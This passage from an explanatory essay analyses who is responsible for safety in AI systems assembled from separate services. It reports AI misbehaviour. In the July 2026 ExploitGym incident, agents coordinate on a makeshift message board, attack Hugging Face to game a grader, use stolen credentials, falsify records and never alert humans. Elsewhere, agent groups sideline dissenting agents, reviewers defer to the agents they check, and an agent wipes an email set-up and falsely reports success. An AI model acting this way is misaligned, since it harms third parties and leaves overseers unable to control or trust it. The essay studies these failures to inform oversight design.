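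The developer can filter out knowledge but has no equivalent method yet for tendencies, so it still has to align the general model, even if every customer wants only a narrow service. Vendor 2 can largely avoid this problem by limiting its calculator's output to one number. The company that builds the orchestrator depends much more on the developer, because its product needs a model that reads, writes and acts.

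## Do safe parts make a safe whole?

Even if the foundation model's developer and every vendor do their share, the assembled product can still hurt someone. Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's assistant for an antibiotic with a dose of 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. The patient weighs 60 kg, so she needs 300 mg. Her record gives her weight in pounds, and the record reader correctly returns 132. The orchestrator passes the number to the dose calculator, which correctly multiplies it by 5 and returns 660 mg. The doctor glances at the draft and confirms it. The ordering service then sends it to the pharmacy, and the patient gets more than twice the right dose.

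Every part met its specification. Vendor 1 had promised to return the figure in the record, and vendor 2 had promised to multiply whatever figure it received by the dose per kilogram. Neither vendor could have found the mistake by repeating its own tests.

More accurate parts reduce ordinary errors. If each of four steps is right 99% of the time and the steps fail independently, all four are right about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 99.6%. But greater accuracy would not help this patient, because no step went wrong. The assistant will still give 2.2 times the right dose to every patient whose record is in pounds.

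### A simple model of connected services

Vojta Kovarik and his collaborators wanted to study one technical problem from Drexler's report, but first had to work out what the basic terms meant. Kovarik then wrote *AI Services as a Research Paradigm* (2020), which includes a simple model. Each service takes inputs, produces outputs, and has a loss function that measures how bad its outputs are. Developers use the loss function to train the service. Connections carry one service's outputs to another's inputs. People can be services too, so the model includes the doctor who confirms the order as well as the calculator.

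The overdose fits into this model with two services. The record reader turns the patient's record into a number *y*₁, and the calculator turns *y*₁ into a dose *y*₂. The losses might look like this:

- record reader: *L*₁ = the difference between *y*₁ and the number in the record
- calculator: *L*₂ = the difference between *y*₂ and 5 × *y*₁
- patient: *L* = the difference between *y*₂ and 5 × her weight in kilograms

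Here *L*₁ and *L*₂ are both zero, while *L* is 360 mg. Nobody trained or tested anything on *L*. Training both services on *L* would remove the mismatch, but it would also tie them more closely together, and Shah pointed out that closer ties make services harder to check.

Services can also cause harm together without misunderstanding each other. Pierucci and colleagues argue that when trading agents collude, each may be doing exactly what its owner asked. Every agent meets its own goal, and customers pay more because no agent's goal includes protecting them.

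Kovarik thought that most of the classic AI safety problems would reappear in systems of services, either inside one service or in a version that affects the whole system, but he said he did not yet know how to translate them. Shah commented that the post's list of research problems was so broad that it resembled the question of how to design a good society that can cope with new technology. He would have looked to economists and political theorists for many of the answers. Another commenter, Michael Dennis, accepted the comparison but thought the work still needed AI researchers, because somebody has to make AI systems respond to laws, norms and contracts as people do. The overdose supports Dennis's point. The two vendors could sign a contract about units, but it would protect patients only if someone turned it into a check that the software runs.

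### Privacy adds up, but fairness may not

A property composes if the whole has it whenever the parts do. Some useful properties nearly compose, with a guarantee that weakens by a known amount for each added part. For example, if each of four steps has at most a 1% chance of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most 4%, even if the failures are not independent.

Differential privacy works in a similar way. It limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person. Suppose a hospital counts its patients with diabetes and adds random noise before publishing the number. The release has a privacy loss of at most ε if adding or removing one patient's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.72. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so a reader learns very little about whether a particular patient has diabetes.

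If the hospital makes *k* such releases, each with fresh noise, the factors multiply:

exp(ε) × exp(ε) × … × exp(ε) = exp(*k*ε)

The total privacy loss is therefore at most *k*ε. For twelve monthly releases at 0.1 each, the total is at most 1.2, which corresponds to a factor of about 3.3. This protection is weaker, but the hospital can calculate it before publishing anything, without studying how the twelve numbers might interact.

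If vendor 1 and vendor 2 both publish statistics about the same patients, each can stay within its own limit without knowing the total. The mathematics removes nearly all the work of analysing the combination, but someone still has to calculate the total, a small job that belongs to neither vendor.

Cynthia Dwork, who helped invent differential privacy, later studied whether fairness composes too. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) mostly uses a definition called individual fairness. It requires that two people's chances of a good result differ by no more than the people themselves differ in ways relevant to the decision. Two equally qualified people must therefore have the same chance of seeing a job advertisement.

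Their main example is a web page with room for one advertisement. A job advertiser and a seller of household goods each decide whether to bid for a visitor's attention. Suppose Ana and Beth are equally qualified, and the job advertiser bids for each of them 80% of the time. Ana is much more interested in household goods, so the seller bids for her 70% of the time and for Beth only 10% of the time. (The percentages are invented.) Both advertisers are fair by the definition. But suppose the seller pays more and wins whenever both bid. The chance of seeing the job advertisement is then

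(1 − chance that the seller bids) × (chance that the job advertiser bids)

That gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% for Ana and 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% for Beth. The two women are equally qualified but have very different chances of hearing about the job, although neither advertiser has treated them unfairly. Dwork and Ilvento prove that changing the rule for settling ties would not solve the problem in general. For any two tasks that distinguish between people at all, there are advertisers that are each fair alone but unfair together under any such rule.

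They also propose a repair in which the website first picks one of the two advertisers at random, then lets only that one decide whether to show its advertisement. If the website picks each advertiser half the time, both women see the job advertisement 40% of the time. The website can do this without changing either advertiser's system or asking for their cooperation, but it fills less of its space. Beth, for example, sees an advertisement 45% of the time, down from 82% under the old arrangement.

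An advertiser that tries to solve the problem alone can make it harder to see. Suppose the job advertiser notices that too few women see its advertisements and starts bidding more for women. The seller of household goods values new mothers most and still outbids it for them, so the extra job advertisements go to women without young children. The advertisements now reach as many women as men, but mothers still don't hear about the jobs. The job advertiser may have no lawful way to find out which visitors are mothers.

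Combining decisions can also raise a false alarm about unfairness. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of getting into a college, while half of group A has a 50% chance and the other half is certain to get in. Both groups average 75%. If everyone applies twice, with independent decisions, the chance of at least one acceptance is 93.75% in group B but averages 87.5% in group A. The group averages now differ, yet the gap between any two individuals' chances has shrunk or stayed the same. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately cannot show whether the whole system is fair or unfair.

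### Writing down what each part assumes

The calculator's specification was incomplete, since multiplying by 5 is correct only when the weight is in kilograms. Assume-guarantee reasoning, a method from software verification, requires engineers to write such conditions down. For each component, they state that if its inputs satisfy assumption *A*, its outputs will satisfy guarantee *G*. They check each component against its own statement. Then, for every connection, they check that the first component's guarantee implies the second component's assumption.

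| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Record reader | The record contains a weight | The output is the number in the record |
| Dose calculator | The input is a weight in kilograms | The output is 5 mg for each kilogram |

"The number in the record" does not imply "a weight in kilograms", so the connection fails the check before any patient gets a dose. The easiest fix is probably to have the record reader convert every weight to kilograms and guarantee the unit.

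Written assumptions and guarantees save a great deal of work. If each of four parts could be in any of 1,000 states, the whole assistant could be in a trillion. Engineers can instead examine each part's 1,000 states separately, then check a few connections. Vendor 2 can also replace its calculator without anyone retesting the other parts, as long as the new version keeps the old guarantee and assumes nothing more. This is software engineering's strongest support for Drexler's hope that people can test components once and reuse them.

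The method still depends on someone thinking of the right assumption. An engineer who has only seen weights in kilograms may not write down the unit. The components also have to meet their guarantees. The interface specification for NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter required metric units, but one ground program supplied its figures in pound-force seconds, and NASA lost the spacecraft in 1999.

Language models are a harder case because the orchestrator's input is whatever a doctor types, whereas a calculator's input is a number that engineers can describe exactly. Nobody can write a precise assumption that covers all sensible requests and excludes the misleading ones, or prove that the model's replies will meet a guarantee. Engineers can give the model a narrow connection to the other parts, such as a form with fields for the weight and unit. They can then reason strictly about the form, but they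 still have to test how the model fills it in.

### Why Leveson places safety in the system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of whole systems, not of individual components. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, another spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. When the craft unfolded its legs during the descent, their sensors probably sent a brief false signal, as engineers expected such sensors to do. The software was written to treat that signal as a landing, so it shut off the engines while the craft was still above the ground. The legs and the software both worked as their designers intended.

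Leveson therefore separates safety from reliability. A calculator that returns 660 mg every time it receives 132 is perfectly reliable, but it will harm patients. One that returns no dose for half of all requests is unreliable, but it may be fairly safe if a pharmacist then works out the dose by hand. When the danger comes from how the parts interact, making each part more reliable may not make an accident any less likely.

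Her method starts with an accident and identifies the conditions the system's behaviour must meet to prevent it. In the hospital, one such condition is that no order reaches the pharmacy until someone or something has compared the dose with a weight in known units. The analyst then identifies who or what enforces the condition, which may involve equipment, staff, managers and regulators. Starting with an overdose soon leads an engineer to ask where the weight comes from, while the record reader's specification would give them no reason to consider overdoses.

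Differential privacy is consistent with Leveson because its definition fixes in advance what counts as a loss, and that loss is the same wherever the hospital publishes the number. Safety in Leveson's sense, by contrast, includes facts about the setting that no vendor can build into a component. Whether 300 mg is safe, for example, depends on the patient's kidneys, her other medicines and how recently a nurse last gave her a dose.

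Component tests are still useful under her argument, since a calculator that multiplies incorrectly is dangerous in every hospital. But her argument limits how much work those tests can save, because someone still has to find out which units the calculator receives in each hospital, unless the hospitals all use the same connection.

### Groups of language models at work

Leveson's examples come from machines that engineers specified in detail. In a group of language-model agents, much of the specification is ordinary prose, and the agents write many of the messages themselves. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of such groups working on tasks, from seven popular software frameworks, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Human annotators who classified the same records agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect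 agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The types fall into three broad groups: poor specification, poor coordination and poor checking of the result. In the hospital, specification would be poor if an orchestrator's instructions never mentioned children. Coordination would be poor if a record reader found two different weights and reported only one. Checking would be poor if an order went out without anyone comparing the dose with the weight.

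Failure rates ran from 41% to 86.7%. Cemri and colleagues got better results from the same model by redesigning the group around it, which is good evidence that some failures came from the group's design and not from the model's abilities. The rates are less useful because they depend on how hard the tasks were, and because models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are far behind those that companies use in late 2026. Most failures were unfinished or incorrect work, which is a safety problem only when someone's safety depends on the work.

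A list of failure types helps an integrator investigate a fault more than it helps predict one. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an engineer who knows only a system's design can't tell from the list which of the 14 failures to expect. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer list of failures in messages between agents, meant to help people spot them early. This list draws only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same faults occur in discussions that reached the right answer. The paper also warns that a company could add superficial monitoring to make an unreliable system look trustworthy.

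Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how much it matters how agents are arranged. They ran 260 combinations of arrangements, tasks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six sets of tasks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software repair and command-line work. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

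One arrangement was a single agent. In an independent group, agents worked separately and the system collected their answers. A centralised group sent everything through an orchestrator, a decentralised group let the agents talk directly to each other, and a hybrid group combined the two.

A centralised group scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On planning, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. These are relative changes, so if a single agent scored 30%, a group would score about 54% in the best case and 9% in the worst.

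Kim and colleagues also measured how far agents' mistakes spread into the final result. Independent groups amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralised groups by a factor of 4.4. The researchers attribute the difference to the orchestrator, which can stop an error before it combines the results. The centralised figure is still well above 1, so an orchestrator reduces the spread of errors without preventing it. It also makes the system depend heavily on one component, and the orchestrator in the hospital passed on 132 without requesting its unit.

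Groups did badly partly because their agents had to share a fixed computing budget. Each agent had less room to work, and agents lost information when they summarised what they knew for one another. A company willing to pay for more computing might see smaller losses. Kim and colleagues built a formula from their measurements to predict performance. It explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, but it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the test cases they had held back.

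Groups also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. When a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to make the results worse. This fits Shah's prediction that single systems would replace collections of services as they improved. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a similar finding that one agent with the same tools and information often matches a group at much lower cost. An integrator that splits a job among agents may therefore take on extra safety work and get a worse product.

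### Aligned agents in a less aligned group

A group can also do its job well while behaving badly. Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, warned that knowing about a group's members might not be enough to predict the group's harmful behaviour. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the same jobs to a single agent and to a group of agents that all used the same model. Most of the team works at Anthropic, and the main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

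The jobs had built-in conflicts between business results and ethics. Ten of the twelve were to write a consultant's proposal and were based on major enforcement actions by US federal agencies. One was to propose how a regional bank could grow and raise its profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. The single agent had to imagine a discussion among consultants before it wrote its report. In the group, agents with different roles, such as research director, cost analyst or web search intern, emailed each other until one wrote the proposal.

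The other two jobs were to write software. The first program had to recommend news articles to get as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to be more popular. The second had to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers could score both programs by running them on new data.

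On average, the groups did better on business goals and worse on ethics. A language model graded the proposals' ethics by how well they followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. On the original scale from 1 to 7, single agents led by 2.92 points with refusals included and by 2.27 without them.

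Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also scored the groups lower than the single agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the groups an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The language model grader gave 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap, and its ratings agreed only moderately with the human ones. The human raters were crowdworkers, not specialists in ethics or law.

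Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why this happened. A manager agent split each job into smaller tasks, and ethical limits it left out of the tasks tended to get lost. Agents that saw the whole proposal raised concerns, while agents with a narrow task, such as projecting profits, usually did not. As with the missing unit in the hospital, one part relied on something that another part never received.

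Drexler wants each service to have a narrow task so that it gains nothing from acquiring power, but the same narrowness makes a service less likely to detect that it is contributing to a harmful job. People can exploit this by splitting a harmful job into tasks that each look harmless.

Agents that did notice a problem often failed to change the result. When some agents refused to take part or raised concerns by email, the others stopped writing to them and carried on. A developer that tested the model alone would count those refusals as successes. In the software jobs, agents reviewing each other's code often approved it without comparing it with their own work.

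Changing the structure of the group did not solve the problem. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 groups of 3 to 16 agents with different roles, hierarchies and contact lists. Hierarchies and groups built around a central agent did slightly worse on both business and ethics. Replacing agents told to ignore ethics with agents given harmless instructions improved the ethics scores but lowered the business scores.

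The choice of model mattered more. The table gives the group's average score minus the single agent's on each kind of job, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Job | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business gap, Opus 4.1 | Business gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
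| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

With the newer Opus 4.5, the gaps nearly disappeared in two kinds of job and stayed the same in the third. The OpenAI models in the study mostly showed no gap, but this is only partly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in a group. GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, which made its groups less effective than a single agent. Shen and colleagues also graded these models against OpenAI's published specification and found differences in only some of the scenarios.

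So groups of aligned agents are not always less aligned than their members. The jobs were also designed to make ethics and profit conflict, so they can't show how often a group would misbehave in ordinary work. But they establish that a model that behaves well on its own can stop doing so when an integrator puts several copies of it together, even if nobody is trying to misuse them.

The change from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 also shows that testing a single agent might reveal little about a group. On the consultancy jobs, the single agent's ethics score rose by 0.066, too little to distinguish from chance, while the group's rose by about 0.5. On news recommendations, both rose by 0.213. An integrator that tested only the single agent would have expected its news product to improve most. It would have missed the much larger improvement in its consultancy product, and could have missed an equally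 large decline.

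## Will separate services catch each other's mistakes?

An integrator that can't predict how a group of services will behave might add another service to check their work. In the hospital, a second language model could read each draft order before the doctor does and flag doses that look wrong. Drexler relies heavily on services that test other services, criticise their plans and monitor them in use. If such checks work, a hospital can buy much of its safety work ready-made. They fail if the checker cooperates with the service it checks, or if both make the same mistakes.

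### How Drexler would prevent collusion

People would like to use very capable AI to solve safety problems, for example by asking one system a question and having others assess the answer. The usual objection is that untrustworthy systems might collude by giving deceptive answers and covering for one another. Drexler replies that untrustworthy systems can together give trustworthy answers if their designers make collusion hard. He lists five conditions that favour collusion, five that disrupt it, and five design choices that he thinks create the disruptive conditions.

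| | Favours collusion (A) | Disrupts collusion (B) | Design choice (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part | Several different systems compete to propose answers |
| 2 | The scheme survives if some refuse | The scheme fails unless all join | Different critics check each answer, and any one can expose a deception |
| 3 | The systems are alike, with shared histories and aims | The systems differ, and some have opposed aims | Proposers and critics have independent or opposed objectives |
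| 4 | Decisions repeat, and everyone can see them | Each decision happens once, and most actions are hidden | Fixed copies handle each problem with no memory of the last |
| 5 | All the systems know that these conditions hold | The systems lack shared knowledge of their circumstances | Each system gets only the information its task needs |

Suppose a service proposes a treatment plan with a hidden flaw, and five critics from different developers examine it. The deception works only if all five keep quiet. The proposer has no history with them, can't tell what information they have, and will have no later chance to reward their silence. Drexler thinks such arrangements require little extra effort, because people want competing proposals and several critics anyway to get better answers. He concludes that adding more untrustworthy systems can make the whole safer.

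Whether separate services catch each other's mistakes depends mostly on how different they are. A hundred critics are little better than one if they are copies, because a flaw that one overlooks or hides will probably get past the rest. If every copy is inclined to collude, they can do so even when the scheme needs all of them to take part. Taking away memory and information makes it harder for services to agree to collude, but copies may not need an agreement, since each can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself.

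In a footnote, Drexler considers a worst case: superintelligent systems in near isolation might infer that others like themselves exist and decide to collude without communicating. He answers that they would also infer that different systems exist, including critics with opposing roles, and would recognise that deception is too risky. That is a fair answer if the critics really are different. If every service in the hospital runs on the same foundation model, a system that reasoned this well would conclude that deception carried little risk.

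### How much a second checker adds

Services don't have to collude to fail together. Two honest checkers can simply overlook the same error. The share of errors that gets past both is

(share the first misses) × (share of those that the second also misses)

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors on their own. Out of 1,000 wrong doses, 100 would get past the first. If the checkers' misses are independent, the second would miss 10% of those 100, so 10 doses (1%) would get past both. If the second instead misses half of what the first missed, 50 doses (5%) would get past both.

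The second checker catches 90% of errors in both cases, so its vendor could honestly advertise the same figure. The vendor can't measure how many errors get past both checkers without access to the first one. The integrator has both, so it could plant 1,000 known errors and count how many the pair misses.

Checkers can also fail together because they get the same information. In the earlier overdose, the record reader passed on a weight of 132 without its unit, pounds. Any number of language models could have approved the resulting dose, even if they were trained differently, because they would all have started from the same figure. A nurse could have caught the mistake by weighing the patient.

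### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards. One, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

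On the Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs of models chose the same answer on 42.3% of the questions that both got wrong. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed on 12.7%. On HELM they agreed on 60%, compared with 33% at random.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, unlike the 50% in the example above. A checker that compares an answer with its own will still flag an error if its own answer is wrong in a different way. Suppose a service gives 1,000 wrong answers, and the checker would get 300 of those questions wrong too. At Helm's rate of 60%, the checker would approve 180 of the wrong answers, compared with 100 if its mistakes fell at random.

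Buying the checker from another company helps somewhat. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for other factors. Sharing an architecture, or basic design, added about 8 points. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points. Models with a shared base can also pass traits to each other through unrelated data.

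More accurate models also had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. By the Helm estimates, two models of average accuracy would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. This is a problem for Drexler, because customers usually want the most accurate models. An accurate checker may still be the best choice because it makes fewer mistakes, but it is less independent of the model it checks than their different brand names suggest.

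Models sold under different brands can still make the same mistakes. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

Part of the agreement may be harmless. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models would be expected to agree more often than if they chose wrong answers at random. If the official answer is wrong, two models that answer correctly will seem to share an error. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. But accurate models also shared more errors in a different task, in which 20 models rated how well résumés suited particular jobs and the researchers compared the ratings with human ones.

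The researchers used those ratings to simulate a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Weak applicants should do badly everywhere, so these rejections aren't all mistakes. But an applicant whom one firm's model underrates can't count on independent ratings from the other 19 firms.

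Shared errors also distort grades. When one model graded others against its own answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This overrating was larger for some models from the judge's own company. The judge underrated models more accurate than itself because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A developer that uses its best model to grade the cheaper services built on its technology may therefore be unintentionally too lenient.

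A second team, Goel and colleagues (2025), reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes and that models acting as judges favour models like themselves. Their measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy and includes the probability each model gave to each answer. One of the judges, Google's Gemma 2 27B, assessed 38 models, including some from Meta and Microsoft.

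But services don't all have to be language models. A simple program that rejects any dose above a fixed maximum has weaknesses too, but probably different ones from a language model's. Drexler's conditions also include different information and opposed aims. Kim and colleagues didn't test these, because every model on the leaderboards answered the same questions and none had a reason to find fault with another. Their results therefore weaken the case for using one language model to check another, but leave more hope for other kinds of checks.

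### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on whether AI agents restrain one another. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It started tens of thousands of agents meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face's systems.

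These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. OpenAI could remove non-public details from their account, but the investigators state that they note any removal that was important to their conclusions.

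The agents communicated by leaving notes in a shared store of software packages, which OpenAI had provided for other purposes. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They asked for help, shared results, assigned tasks, and developed conventions for claiming tasks and vetoing plans. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments made while it was active.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for a way to make the automatic grader pass them anyway, and most attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the grader worked.

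Few agents objected. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Agents often noted that the attack went beyond their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that refused to take part. Another avoided actions that could have rebooted or deleted Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials.

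A veto did stop one agent's plan to email the owner of a private dataset. The agent asked the others for consent and dropped the plan when one objected, although METR thinks the objector itself probably joined the attack. The convention was less effective in another case, where an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead.

METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others reasoned that they had no way to do it, though they didn't look for one.

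People also missed chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier round of the test, and OpenAI's responders traced the activity to agents using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the store offline after a more serious alert on 5 July, but the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't grasp how important the messages were, and testing resumed on 7 July.

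### Comparing the incident with Drexler's conditions

Four of Drexler's five conditions for collusion were largely met. The attack did not need every agent, so a single refusal made no difference (A2). About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the agents had similar tasks and a common interest in fooling the grader (A3). The board lasted for days, and any agent that found it could read the others' posts (A4). Agents understood much of this about one another (A5), although some of their beliefs were false, including some about how the grader worked.

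A1 is the exception because it involved 1,200 agents. Drexler expected large numbers to make collusion harder, but here they mainly provided more labour. The agents divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run risky experiments for the others.

Large numbers would have helped if the agents had made independent decisions. Suppose each of the 700 attackers had a separate 1% chance of alerting a person. The chance that none would is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than 0.1%. Either the real chance was far below 1%, or the agents' decisions were closely linked. Both are plausible for copies of one model, so having many agents offers little protection unless they also differ.

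OpenAI's intended design was closer to Drexler's advice than the outcome suggests. Each agent was supposed to work on its own task without contact with the others, much as in C4 and C5, but one shared component broke this separation. An integrator that relies on keeping services separate therefore has to check every place where one service can leave something for another to read, including logs, shared files and databases.

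The incident can't show whether services from different companies would have behaved the same way, because most of the other agents involved were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also an OpenAI model. Training may explain some of the cooperation. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and later found that it had sometimes used improvised channels during training. A vendor's dose calculator would not have been trained this way. But METR mentions reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents.

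Copies of the same model may also find it unusually easy to cooperate. METR noticed that agents seemed to understand very short messages with almost no context, perhaps because the same or similar models were working on similar tasks. Dissimilar services might need to explain more, which would give a monitor more to read. But most language models can read plain English, so these services could still cooperate, only more slowly.

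### When a model's job is to criticise

No agent on the message board had the job of checking the others, so the incident didn't test the claims of Drexler's critics either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the models were running under reduced safeguards. One safeguard OpenAI offers customers of Codex, its programming tool, is a separate model that reviews risky actions before the main model carries them out. In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

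This is encouraging for Drexler because it suggests that a different role can make up for some lack of diversity. But it is the company's own early result, and the attackers weren't trying to fool that reviewer. They did spend days looking for ways to fool a grader they wrongly believed would read their records. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the records it examined, all small and obvious tests. A reviewer that relied on records with better forgeries might miss a lot.

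METR's experience with its own AI reviewers was less encouraging. The records were far too long for people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though it was one of the models under investigation. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading.

In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description. The AI reviewer's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI reviewer to check the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the action. METR saw no evidence that either reviewer was lying, but the second failed to correct the first, and only people noticed the mistake.

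The hospital could ask a pharmacist to reread some orders that both of its AI services approved. Suppose one order in fifty contains an error and the two services together miss 5% of errors. About one approved order in a thousand is then wrong, so the pharmacist would have to reread thousands of orders to estimate the rate. Planting known errors takes much less work, but it tests only for mistakes somebody has already thought of.

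## How to divide the duties

Somebody has to plant the known errors, pay the pharmacist and act on what she finds. The hospital, the integrator and both vendors could each give a reason why someone else should do it. The law settles some of these disputes, but it can put a duty on the wrong organisation, so it helps to ask first who ought to have it.

### Three tests

A duty should go to someone who knows of the danger, can act on it, and can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Economists who study law call whoever meets the last condition the least cost avoider, and *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) applies the principle to AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar criteria: contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm. Contribution matters most in deciding who should pay for an accident.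 It is a poorer guide to who should prevent one, because a nurse with a set of scales can stop an overdose she did nothing to cause.

Suppose vendor 1 needs ten days to make its record reader convert every weight to kilograms. If 200 hospitals each spent two days fixing the problem themselves, they would spend 400 days in total, so it takes far less work for vendor 1 to fix it. However, a precaution also has to be effective. Adding a line of small print that tells doctors to check units would take almost no work, but it would probably prevent very few errors.

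The tests can also point to different organisations. Vendor 1 can make the change most cheaply but may not know that some wards record weights in pounds. The hospital knows this but can't alter the software. The duty then has to be split, so the hospital must tell vendor 1 and vendor 1 must make the change.

A company could try to avoid responsibility under the first test by not looking for dangers. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, prevent this by asking what a reasonably informed organisation in the same role would have foreseen. By that standard, a company that sells software for reading medical records should expect some weights to be recorded in pounds.

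Nobody passes all three tests for every danger, partly because organisations in different roles have different knowledge and abilities. Reed and colleagues, who work on technology law, write that the companies that adapt a model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, although their changes affect the settings where harm occurs.

### The problem of many hands

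When many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in the 1990s. Sometimes one person is at fault but nobody can find out who, and sometimes everyone knows what happened but no one did anything very wrong. The overdose caused by a weight in pounds is mostly the second kind. Both vendors kept their promises, the integrator never thought to ask about units, and the doctor trusted a draft that looked like hundreds of correct ones.

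*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases from a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, an email account, lasting memory and unrestricted use of a computer's command line. In one case, someone other than the owner asked an agent to delete a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped the owner's whole email set-up and reported success, although the secret was still recoverable.

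Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be to blame: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the agent software, and the company that trained the model. They don't choose among the five. They point out that psychology, philosophy and law would approach the question differently, and conclude that under current designs nobody can clearly assign or enforce responsibility.

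The three tests narrow the list somewhat. Anyone who gives an agent full control of a computer knows that it can delete things, and a backup or a restricted account is easy to set up. In this study, the researchers themselves gave the agent unrestricted access. The model's developer could train it to be more cautious with strangers, but the model cannot reliably identify who owns a mail server.

Blame is harder to assign when agents deal with one another. In another case, a stranger planted an editable list of rules in one agent's memory, and that agent shared the link with a second agent without being asked. This gave the stranger a way to influence an agent he had never contacted. These demonstrations show that such things can happen, but not how often. The remarks on blame are the researchers' own reasoning, not a measurement of how people or courts assign it.

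### What engineers say about their own share

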